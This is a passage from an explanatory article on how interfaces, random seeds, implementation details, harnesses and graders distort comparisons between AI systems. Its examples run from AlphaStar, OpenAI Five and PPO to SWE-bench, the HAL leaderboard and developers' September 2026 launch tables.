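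| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafted | One |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | Drafted | One |

OpenAI switched to one courier on August 18, 2018, four days before the two losses at The International, Dota's largest tournament. According to the same entry in its list of changes, it also removed observations that the developers called "cheating". The new courier rule may have contributed to the losses, but the opponents and the version of the game had also changed, and OpenAI Five had already lost two games to Team Secret under the easier rule. Its later wins don't isolate the effect of the interface either, because by then the agent had trained for months longer and its network had grown from about 44 million to more than 150 million parameters.

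One large restriction remained in the match against OG. Both teams had to choose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117. This made a big difference to the draft, in which the teams take turns picking. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, few enough for OpenAI to calculate its agent's estimated chance of winning with every one. With 117 there would be about 22 quadrillion. In the first game, the agent's estimate of its own chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. That is only the agent's estimate, but it suggests that the restricted pool may have given OpenAI Five an advantage before play began.

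Soon afterwards, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that people abandoned. Without those games, it won 99.0%. Even so, Canaan and colleagues report that one team beat it ten times in a row. Champions playing a short match have little time to find such a weakness.

### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues divide fairness between people and machines into seven kinds.

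| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information in the same form? | AlphaStar's whole-map view |
| Output | Can both sides take the same actions, with the same speed and precision? | AlphaStar's bursts in battle |
| Experience | Have both sides played for the same amount of time? | Up to 200 years of play for each AlphaStar agent of 2018 |
| Knowledge | Have both sides had access to the same records and advice? | The 971,000 human games from which AlphaStar learned in 2019 |
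| Compute | Do both sides have the same computing power? | Up to 1,536 graphics processors updating OpenAI Five's network |
| Psychology | Do fear and tiredness affect both sides? | Nerves in a public match, which affect only the people |
| Common sense | Do both sides have the same general knowledge? | A person's guess that a dragon is dangerous |

When people compete against each other, organisers usually regulate only input and output. Spectators treat everything else as part of a player's skill, so they may praise a person for practising more than anyone else but call the same advantage unfair in a machine. People usually have the advantage in common sense, so the inequalities don't all favour machines. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially a flesh-and-blood human.

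### Does a fair test need pixels?

If complete fairness is impossible, developers have to choose which differences to allow. In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the program's developers, points out that this is true even of chess. At either extreme of time limit, chess does little to test a player's planning. With no limit it becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and with one microsecond per move it mostly tests how efficiently the program is written.

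Canaan and colleagues also defend the use of structured data. They argue that banning it would delay research on strategy until computer vision improved, and that the same demand, taken to an extreme, would require a robot arm to press the keys. Using the screen image would not make the contest equal either, because a program can measure the distance between two objects on a screen far more accurately than a person can.

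This is a good defence of replacing pixels with data, but a poor one of AlphaStar's whole-map view. Choosing where to look is part of StarCraft strategy, because a player who watches one battle may miss an attack elsewhere. The October 2019 version of AlphaStar received structured data but still had to move a camera, which showed that developers can keep this choice in the game without testing vision. OpenAI Five did not have to move a camera. Berner and colleagues did not believe that its access to information significantly biased the comparison with people, but AlphaStar's weaker results with a camera are a reason to doubt this.

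Speed is harder to judge, because there is no clear line between acting quickly and thinking quickly. The right limit depends on the claim being tested. An engineer who wants a system to control many machines at once would want to keep its superhuman speed, but a test of whether a program plans better than a professional player needs strict limits on both speed and precision.

One can object to DeepMind's explanation of the January result without dismissing AlphaStar's achievement. Irpan (2019) observed that whenever AI does something new, people find a reason to dismiss it, often by pointing to something inhuman in how it works. But a win is evidence about a player with a particular interface, under particular rules. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 with 17 heroes and immediate access to data on every visible unit. The match did not test whether it could have beaten them with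 a camera and all 117 heroes.

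## Random seeds, code details and averages in reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2021

A comparison between two programs can mislead even when both follow the same rules and use the same interface. From 2017, several research groups repeated well-known reinforcement learning experiments and found that gains credited to new algorithms often came from lucky runs, extra tuning or code that the original papers barely mentioned. Many of these experiments used simulated bodies, such as HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, which a program must learn to move forward.

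### Ten runs of one algorithm

Training depends partly on chance. A random seed is a number that starts the computer's random number generator, which affects the network's initial weights and the actions it tries. Two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds can therefore end with very different scores.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and few readers would have doubted a paper that presented one as an improvement on the other. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, meaning that chance alone should produce a difference this large less than twice in a thousand tries. That figure is probably too small, because the test covered the whole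 course of training and successive points on a learning curve are not independent.

Five runs was normal at the time. Henderson and colleagues listed seven earlier papers, most of which averaged results over three to five runs. Two reported only their best few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that Henderson and colleagues also used only five seeds, and recommends calculating in advance how many are needed.

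### What the best of five runs is worth

Suppose that an algorithm scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. A researcher who trains it five times and reports the average will get about 50. One who reports the best run will get, on average:

50 + 1.163 × 10 = 61.6

The factor 1.163 is the average maximum of five draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor is larger with more runs.

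| Runs | Average lead of the best run over the true mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 30 | 20.4 points |

Suppose two teams train the same algorithm, and its scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one team reports its best run out of five and the other reports the average of its five, the first will appear to lead by about 11.6 points on average. That lead will look convincing because the standard error of a five-run average is only 4.5 points.

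One defence of reporting only the best of several training runs is that a user could also train several agents and keep the best. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that training five agents and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training one. Five runs give only one result for that algorithm, so researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure several times to estimate its average score. A fair comparison would also allow the rival algorithm five attempts.

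### Network sizes and copies of the code

Henderson and colleagues also varied the size of the network that chooses actions. They compared TRPO with its successor, PPO, on HalfCheetah. The numbers in the first column give the units in each layer, and the scores are averages of five runs.

| Network | PPO | TRPO | PPO minus TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 2,201 | 205 | +1,996 |
| 100, 50, 25 | 1,314 | 306 | +1,008 |
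| 400, 300 | −1,180 | −155 | −1,025 |

PPO wins easily with the smallest network and loses with the largest, though the loss is less certain because it is only about twice its standard error. The choice of network can therefore decide which algorithm wins, even when both use the same one. Henderson and colleagues suggest that PPO may need other settings adjusted when the network is large.

The TRPO scores in the table come from OpenAI's version of the code. With the 64, 64 network and settings matched as far as possible, TRPO's original code averaged 1,939 on HalfCheetah, the version in the rllab library averaged 834, and OpenAI's averaged 205. A new method that scored 1,000 could therefore beat TRPO or lose to it, depending on which version it was compared with. On Hopper, OpenAI's version did about as well as the original, so it wasn't simply broken.

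### How much of PPO's lead came from its code

TRPO, introduced in 2015, and PPO, introduced in 2017, both learn from actions that the current version of the agent has taken. If an update changes the agent's behaviour too much, those actions become a poor guide to further improvement. TRPO therefore limits how far each update can move the probabilities of actions. PPO uses a simpler method called clipping. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be an estimate of how much better the action was than average. PPO maximises the average of

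min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, PPO gains nothing more from a good action once an update has made it 1.2 times as likely.

Researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better scores. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that its paper described briefly or not at all. The code:

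- rescaled and clipped the rewards
- normalised and clipped the observations
- clipped the gradients and the network's predictions of future reward
- set the initial weights differently
- used a different activation function between layers
- sometimes lowered the learning rate during training.

Engstrom and colleagues first ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They had enough computing power to test four of the nine changes, in all 16 combinations. For each combination they tried a range of learning rates with five seeds and kept the best rate, so that a stripped-down version did not have to use settings chosen for the full one. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

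To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the code changes, they then trained PPO without the changes and TRPO with them, using at least 80 agents for each score.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with code changes | PPO without code changes | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison was between standard PPO and plain TRPO. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points, which break down like this:

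2,513 − 2,043 = (2,513 − 2,142) + (2,142 − 2,043) = 371 + 99

The code changes added 371 points to PPO, and the algorithm itself was worth only 99. Measured on TRPO instead, the code changes are worth 423 points and the algorithm 47. Either way, the code's share of PPO's lead is more than half on every task:

| Task | Code's share, measured on PPO | Code's share, measured on TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 111% | 52% |
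| Hopper | 79% | 90% |
| Humanoid | 60% | 202% |

A share above 100% means that PPO would have lost to TRPO if both had used the same code. On Humanoid, the code changes reverse the ranking, with PPO beating TRPO by 674 to 586 when neither has them and losing by 806 to 1,030 when both do. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Unequal tuning is a more plausible explanation. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of code changes for TRPO but gave PPO the standard combination. They also let TRPO's limit on updates vary during training, a change of their own. PPO might have done better on Humanoid after a similar search.

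PPO with the code changes but no clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly above standard PPO, but 2,867 on Walker2d, well below standard PPO's 3,292. Clipping may therefore help on some tasks, although it wasn't the main reason for PPO's lead over TRPO.

This is the closest precedent for the mistake readers may make when they credit a new model with a gain that came from its new harness. Researchers credited clipping with a gain that came mostly from the code around it. The two causes can often be separated in both cases, because most of PPO's code changes also worked with TRPO and an older model can often run in a newer harness. Engstrom and colleagues separated them with the same kind of two-by-two grid that Zhang and colleagues recommend for models and harnesses. The analogy isn't exact, because the code changes affected how the networks learned, while a harness normally doesn't change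 a finished model's weights.

### Averages on Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues examined a different source of error: how researchers summarise scores across many tasks. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives a program only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most papers using it trained each program three or five times per game and reported the median human-normalised score across games.

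The researchers trained six programs 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see how much the published medians could have varied by chance. They found that a reliable median requires 50 to 100 runs, too many for most research projects. They recommended three tools for getting more information from fewer runs.

The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose eight scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.5 and 50. The ordinary mean is 6.7, almost entirely because of the 50. The interquartile mean is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.5. The median is also 0.5, but it uses only the two middle scores, so it usually varies more from one set of runs to another.

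A stratified bootstrap interval shows how uncertain that summary is. With five runs on each of 26 games, it works as follows:

1. For each game, draw five scores at random from its five runs, allowing the same run to appear more than once.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the 130 scores drawn.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

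"Stratified" means the draws happen separately for each game, so every game still contributes five scores. The method works well with about ten runs per game, but with three the intervals are too narrow.

A performance profile keeps more detail than a single number. It shows, for every possible score, the fraction of runs that scored higher. A program whose curve is higher everywhere is better at every level, but curves often cross. On the longer Atari benchmark, a program called IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score, but fewer above some lower scores. Which one is better depends on whether we care more about very high scores or about avoiding low ones.

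These tools and the extra runs changed several published conclusions on Atari 100k. Agarwal and colleagues' 100 runs strongly supported DER as a better program than CURL, a newer one that had appeared to beat it. CURL's developers had tested it ten times during training and reported the highest score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. Much of the reported gain of another program, SUNRISE, over DER arose because its developers had tried eight settings and chosen the best one for each game.

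However, a wide interval does not prove that two programs perform equally well. A program called SPR improved on DER, but the difference was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs and became significant only with more. Someone who saw only the smaller experiments could have dismissed a real advance.

The interquartile mean can hide serious failures because it discards the worst quarter of runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, found that about 5% of DQN's runs on a simple navigation task went very badly. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across many games, where a few trivial or impossible ones can distort an average. It is a poor choice for measuring how often an algorithm fails. Small samples can also miss rare failures. If 5% of runs fail, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten runs will include no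 failures.

### Equal tuning effort

Algorithms have settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, that researchers must choose before training. Researchers usually know their own algorithm much better than its rivals and spend months adjusting it. Patterson and colleagues call this the designer's curse. In one of their examples, DQN looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm on a task called Lunar Lander because its settings had been chosen for another task. DQN improved greatly once they retuned it.

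At a minimum, they recommend testing the same number of settings for every algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and another has two, this could mean six values for the first and six combinations for the second, made from three values of one hyperparameter and two of the other. Otherwise, the algorithm with more attempts gets an advantage even if the settings have no effect, just as the best of ten runs tends to beat the best of five. Researchers should then run the chosen settings again with new seeds and report only those results. The comparison can still be unfair if one team chooses a more sensible range of values to test.

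Patterson and colleagues applied this advice to a well-known result from 2018, in which the algorithm SAC beat an older one, DDPG, on HalfCheetah. They first followed the procedure in the SAC paper, with 30 runs instead of the original five, and got a lower average than the published one. The SAC code had an option, not described in the paper, that makes the agent take random actions for its first 10,000 steps. With this option on, their average matched the published one.

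The spread between runs was still larger than in the paper. When Patterson and colleagues kept only the best five of their 30 runs, the spread came much closer to the paper's. This does not prove that the original researchers had selected their runs, because five runs can also have a small spread by luck.

Finally, they gave DDPG settings tuned for these tasks. When neither algorithm used the random opening phase, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC and probably better. Adding the phase improved both algorithms. DDPG may have had another disadvantage in the original experiment, because one version of the software connecting it to the simulator seemed to mishandle time limits. Some of these problems were hard to avoid in 2018. For instance, evidence for one of the better DDPG settings appeared only that year.

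### Habits that have persisted

Researchers now usually report more runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a survey, describes 5 to 20 runs as standard practice, but warns that tuning and implementation details still make it hard to isolate what a new method contributes. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that misleading claims continue partly because rigorous comparisons take so much computing time.

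Researchers disagree somewhat about what to do when computing time is short. Agarwal and colleagues designed their tools for researchers who can manage only three to ten runs per task. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases. They compare the problem to that of an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat and should therefore choose a different experiment. The positions are partly compatible, because Agarwal and colleagues combine runs from many games, while a claim about a single task must rely on that task's runs alone.

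*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how a few runs can mislead even when researchers report an interval. Three seeds were not enough to tell which methods were better. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

Researchers also still confuse uncertainty about an average with variation between runs. More runs narrow the confidence interval around the average, but they don't make the algorithm more reliable. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO runs failed, yet the range within one standard deviation of the average did not include those failures. Only about a third of the score distributions were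 consistent with a normal distribution, so the factor of 1.163 for the best of five runs, which assumes normally distributed scores, is only approximate.

The same problem now affects reinforcement learning for language models. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) calculates how many seeds each of two methods needs before researchers can reliably detect a difference between them. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is

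n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the 5-point standard deviation measured in that work, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain needs 44, and a 2-point gain needs about 99. Many published gains are around 2 points, and almost nobody runs that many seeds.

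## Tools, graders and published score tables for coding and web agents, 2023 to 2026

Researchers credited PPO's gains to clipping and overlooked the code around it. It is easy to make the same mistake with language-model agents by crediting the model alone, because a new agent often has new tools, prompts and spending limits as well as a new model. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 coding benchmark with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a user's report of a problem, and has to fix the problem. The grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the agent gets credit only if all of them pass.

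### What SWE-agent's commands changed

In the first experiments on SWE-bench, models had no tools. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its whole fix in one reply. The best score was 3.8%. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, let models work step by step instead. They suspected that an ordinary command line, which programmers designed for people, would suit a language model badly, so they wrote a harness with its own commands:

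- Search commands list at most 50 matches and suggest a narrower search if there are more.
- A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines, displays the result and rejects changes that contain syntax errors.

The harness also shortened all but the last five command results to one line each, and ended a run once it had cost $4.

With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points over an ordinary command line. But that figure matches a comparison in which the prompts differed too, because SWE-agent's contained a worked example and the baseline's did not. The paper gives scores for both interfaces, each with and without the example.

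| | Without a worked example | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command line | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 16.3% | 18.0% |

With the same model, the new harness adds 7 points if both agents have the example and 9 if neither does, which is still a large effect.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the harness at a time.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
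| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of command results | 15.0% |

Without the edit command, SWE-agent did no better than an agent using the ordinary command line. The one-at-a-time search, modeled on the search function in programmers' editors, was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to step through every match, which used up its budget or its context window. A 3-point drop is only nine tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

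SWE-agent's developers designed its commands for GPT-4 Turbo, which may have affected the model's ranking. When models had to write a fix in one reply, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on the full SWE-bench benchmark by 3.8% to 1.3%. With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus by 12.5% to 10.5%.

### Simple retries against complex agents

Yang and colleagues tested a plain baseline, but *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that papers on other coding agents often had not. It re-tested three such agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems with example tests. When code failed the example tests, Reflexion had the model write about what went wrong before trying again, LDB had it debug the code, and LATS had it explore alternative solutions.

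The researchers compared these agents with three much simpler methods:

- Retry: ask the same model up to five times, stopping when its code passes the example tests.
- Warming: do the same, but gradually raise the temperature, a setting that makes replies more random.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

Repeated attempts can help a lot when an agent can check its own work. A model that solves a problem in 60% of independent attempts would solve it at least once in five attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), and the example tests would often show which attempt had worked. Unlike reporting only the best run, this method is legitimate, because the agent picks an attempt using tests it is allowed to see. But a rival agent needs the same number of attempts and the same tests before anyone can credit a difference in scores to reflection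 or debugging.

Over five runs of each method, warming was about as accurate as the best complex agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost more than 50 times as much. Escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much.

Kapoor and colleagues thought reflection and debugging might help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench, but that the published comparisons couldn't show it. They recommended reporting cost alongside accuracy, since an agent can often score higher by making more attempts, which costs more. For customers, the reported cost should be the actual price. Mistral had compared models by the number of parameters active at once, which made its Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap to run as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

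### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The same Princeton group then built HAL, a shared evaluation harness for running, recording and grading agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000. Researchers can plug different agent harnesses into HAL, so the group could compare harnesses written for one benchmark with its own Generalist harness, which uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark.

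The specialised harness usually beat the Generalist. SWE-agent won 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks, and CORE-Agent won 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. HAL's leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* also covers newer models, and some of the gaps between harnesses are very large.

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist | Gap |
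|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 points |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% | 34 points |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points under either harness, so the interaction effect for this pair is zero. The choice of harness affects their comparison only if the two models are run under different ones. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the Generalist trails GPT-5 under SWE-agent by 12 points. The harness does change the order of GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, which leads GPT-5 by 8 points under SWE-agent and trails it by 6 under the Generalist.

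That last reversal is weak evidence, because each task is worth 2 points and most scores come from a single run. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the few models with two runs in the same harness, scored 54% in one and 68% in the other. Luck is unlikely to explain gaps of 34 or 48 points, but those gaps may not measure programming ability either. The older model o3 solved 23 of the 50 tasks under one harness and none under the other. The run with no solved tasks had a listed cost of $586, so o3 may have had trouble using the tools in that harness.

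A specialised harness isn't always better than a general one. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in Anthropic's general coding product, according to HAL's page *Claude Code*. With high reasoning effort, it scored 44% in CORE-Agent, which has prompts for this benchmark, and 29% in the Generalist, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*. The difference in effort may also have affected how Claude Code's score compares with the other two.

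Kapoor and colleagues compared two browsing harnesses on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, which mainly works from screenshots. A run of Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, nine times as much as a run of GPT-5 with SeeAct, but their accuracy differed by about two points.

The logs also contained errors that could not be seen in the scores. The instructions in one web benchmark called for a blank answer if an agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions called for a written answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models followed the harness's instructions and lost points. A harness for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench could inflate scores because its prompt contained sample tasks that were also in the test, so the researchers withdrew that harness's results.

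### Harness gaps on SWE-bench Verified

HAL's gaps between harnesses are unusually large. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI's gaps may be smaller partly because HAL's comparison included a general harness that was poorly suited to coding. Epoch AI thinks harness effects are larger for weaker models.

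According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company created the benchmark in 2024 because some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes and some task descriptions were too vague. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to select its 500 tasks.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that a different harness raised GPT-4o from 23% to 33% in one comparison. A version of DeepSeek R1 scored 33% in their own runs and 57.6% in DeepSeek's, which used another harness. They noticed that some models often could not call the tools they were given, which made the attempt fail. They suggest that developers adapt their models to some harnesses more than others. A fixed harness can therefore favour a model trained with similar tools.

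The interface used to connect to a model can also affect its score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. An evaluator using the standard interface could therefore underestimate the model, even with the same prompts and tools.

Epoch AI's scores changed in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits and re-ran key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the improvement as significant and by default plots only scores from the new version. Mixing old and new scores would make models tested after the upgrade look better than they were. The upgrade changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the harness alone.

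Other evaluators also use one harness for every model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no specialised tools. The software developer Willison points out that the official SWE-bench leaderboard uses the same system prompt for every model, so it doesn't measure how good each model developer's own harness is.

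By September 2026, the best models scored close to 100% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Scores this high leave little room for a better harness to help. The differences between them are also small compared with the share of invalid tasks in the benchmark, which Brand and Denain had estimated at 5 to 10%.

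Maintainers of a software project may reject a fix that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated grader, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

### Conversations that nobody graded

HAL had also compared harnesses on TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. It ran nine models with both the Generalist harness and Tool-Calling, a harness written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks whose solution involves the reservation database, models scored 30% with the Generalist, 13 points lower than with Tool-Calling.

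Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, showed that this gap came from the grader. TAU-bench grades a conversation only after it formally ends, which happens when the agent uses certain tools, such as one that transfers the customer to a person, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and HAL then recorded a zero without running the grader. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

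Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the benchmark's rule to the missing conversations, without rerunning any model. The Generalist's overall score rose to 43%, tying it with Tool-Calling. The results for individual models varied.

| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, re-graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
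| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before. Each model had only one or two runs, so the small remaining gaps could reverse with more.

Most of the improvement came from tasks where the agent should look something up and change nothing. TAU-bench counts these as passed if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing can pass. The same rule applied to Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair, but these passes don't show that the Generalist helped those customers. On tasks that required a change, its score rose from 28% to 33%, and the extra passes were real successes because the agent had made the necessary change each time.

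### Doubled costs, mixed-up logs and new graders

Liu found two more errors in HAL's records. The software that logged model calls sometimes recorded one call twice, once for an outer layer of code and once for an inner layer, and HAL added both to the cost. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed on the leaderboard at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. Because only some costs were doubled, the error could change the order of harnesses by cost.

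HAL's logs also mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. To find the correct final state of the database, the grader ran the reference solution in the same environment, which added those steps to the agent's list of actions. This affected 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools but appeared to have completed the entire solution.

A second leaderboard, for TAU-bench's successor τ²-bench, had problems when its developers updated the grader. Liu re-graded saved runs with several versions of the software:

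- In banking, an announced correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- In airline tasks, revised criteria changed 77 of 800 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and reversed the order of two models.
- In telecom tasks, the software misread the type of four files and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed a result.

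HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors in their own records and added warnings to the leaderboard within five weeks of Liu's report. As of November 3, 2026, they had not recalculated the costs.

The audit removes the evidence that a general harness greatly lowers overall scores on TAU-bench Airline, but it does not overturn the gap of 68% to 34% on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The grader there tests the code the agent leaves behind, so a missing end to a conversation should not matter in the same way. That is a reason to expect the gap to survive, but Liu did not confirm it, having checked only the costs in those records. The CORE-Bench gaps need more caution because that benchmark's grader had rejected correct answers over rounding. Liu's findings do not bear directly on the SWE-agent ablations or Epoch AI's figures, which came from other systems.

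Some of HAL's cost differences are also too large for double counting to reverse. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, GPT-5 cost $163 with SWE-agent and $58 with the Generalist. If HAL counted only SWE-agent's costs twice, the correct figure was about $82, which is still higher than the Generalist's. The ninefold cost gap between the two web agents could be anywhere from about fivefold to 18-fold, depending on whether HAL counted one agent's costs twice, and which one.

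### The launch tables of September 2026

Developers' own tables combine many of these problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models in the week before September 5, 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the models' scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%.

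These scores came from more than one experiment. Meta ran Muse Spark itself and took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and Google did much the same for Gemini. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 was identical to the one in Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to the AI company Vellum, so Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to one or two tasks, which is too few to rank the models even if the harnesses were the same.

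The footnotes in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explain some of its scores but not others.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude model | What the page discloses for this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | No harness or token budget |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | Fable 5.1: 67.4% | No harness or token budget |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | Fable 5.1: 31.4% | No harness or token budget |
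| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | Fable 5: 64.9% | Extra instructions for GPT-6 Astra |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% | Opus 5: 70.2% | The benchmark's authors tested Claude, with the official tasks and grading |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | Fable 5.1: 84.3% | Three changes to the test for Claude |

According to a general note, each score is the highest a model reached at any effort level, and OpenAI tested its own models in its research environment or through its API. Taking the highest score gives a model several chances. Kapoor and colleagues found that more effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so the highest score may be partly due to luck.

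GPT-6 Astra's extra instructions on FrontierCode were to avoid unnecessary files, follow the project's conventions and aim for code that the project's maintainers could accept. OpenAI said it had not optimised the instructions for the benchmark and that they resembled those in Codex. The resemblance makes the score more relevant to Codex users. For a comparison of models, Claude should have had the same instructions, or GPT-6 Astra should also have been run without them.

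Published scores for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, a test of computer use, show how much the choice of grading can matter. Anthropic reported 75.4% with modified tasks and grading, and Google copied that figure into its own table. Meta listed 68.3%. OpenAI's figure of 70.2% came from the official settings on a subset of tasks that work offline. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points using OpenAI's figure, but would trail by 2.8 using Anthropic's. OpenAI's choice is easier to defend because both models at least faced the same tasks and grading.

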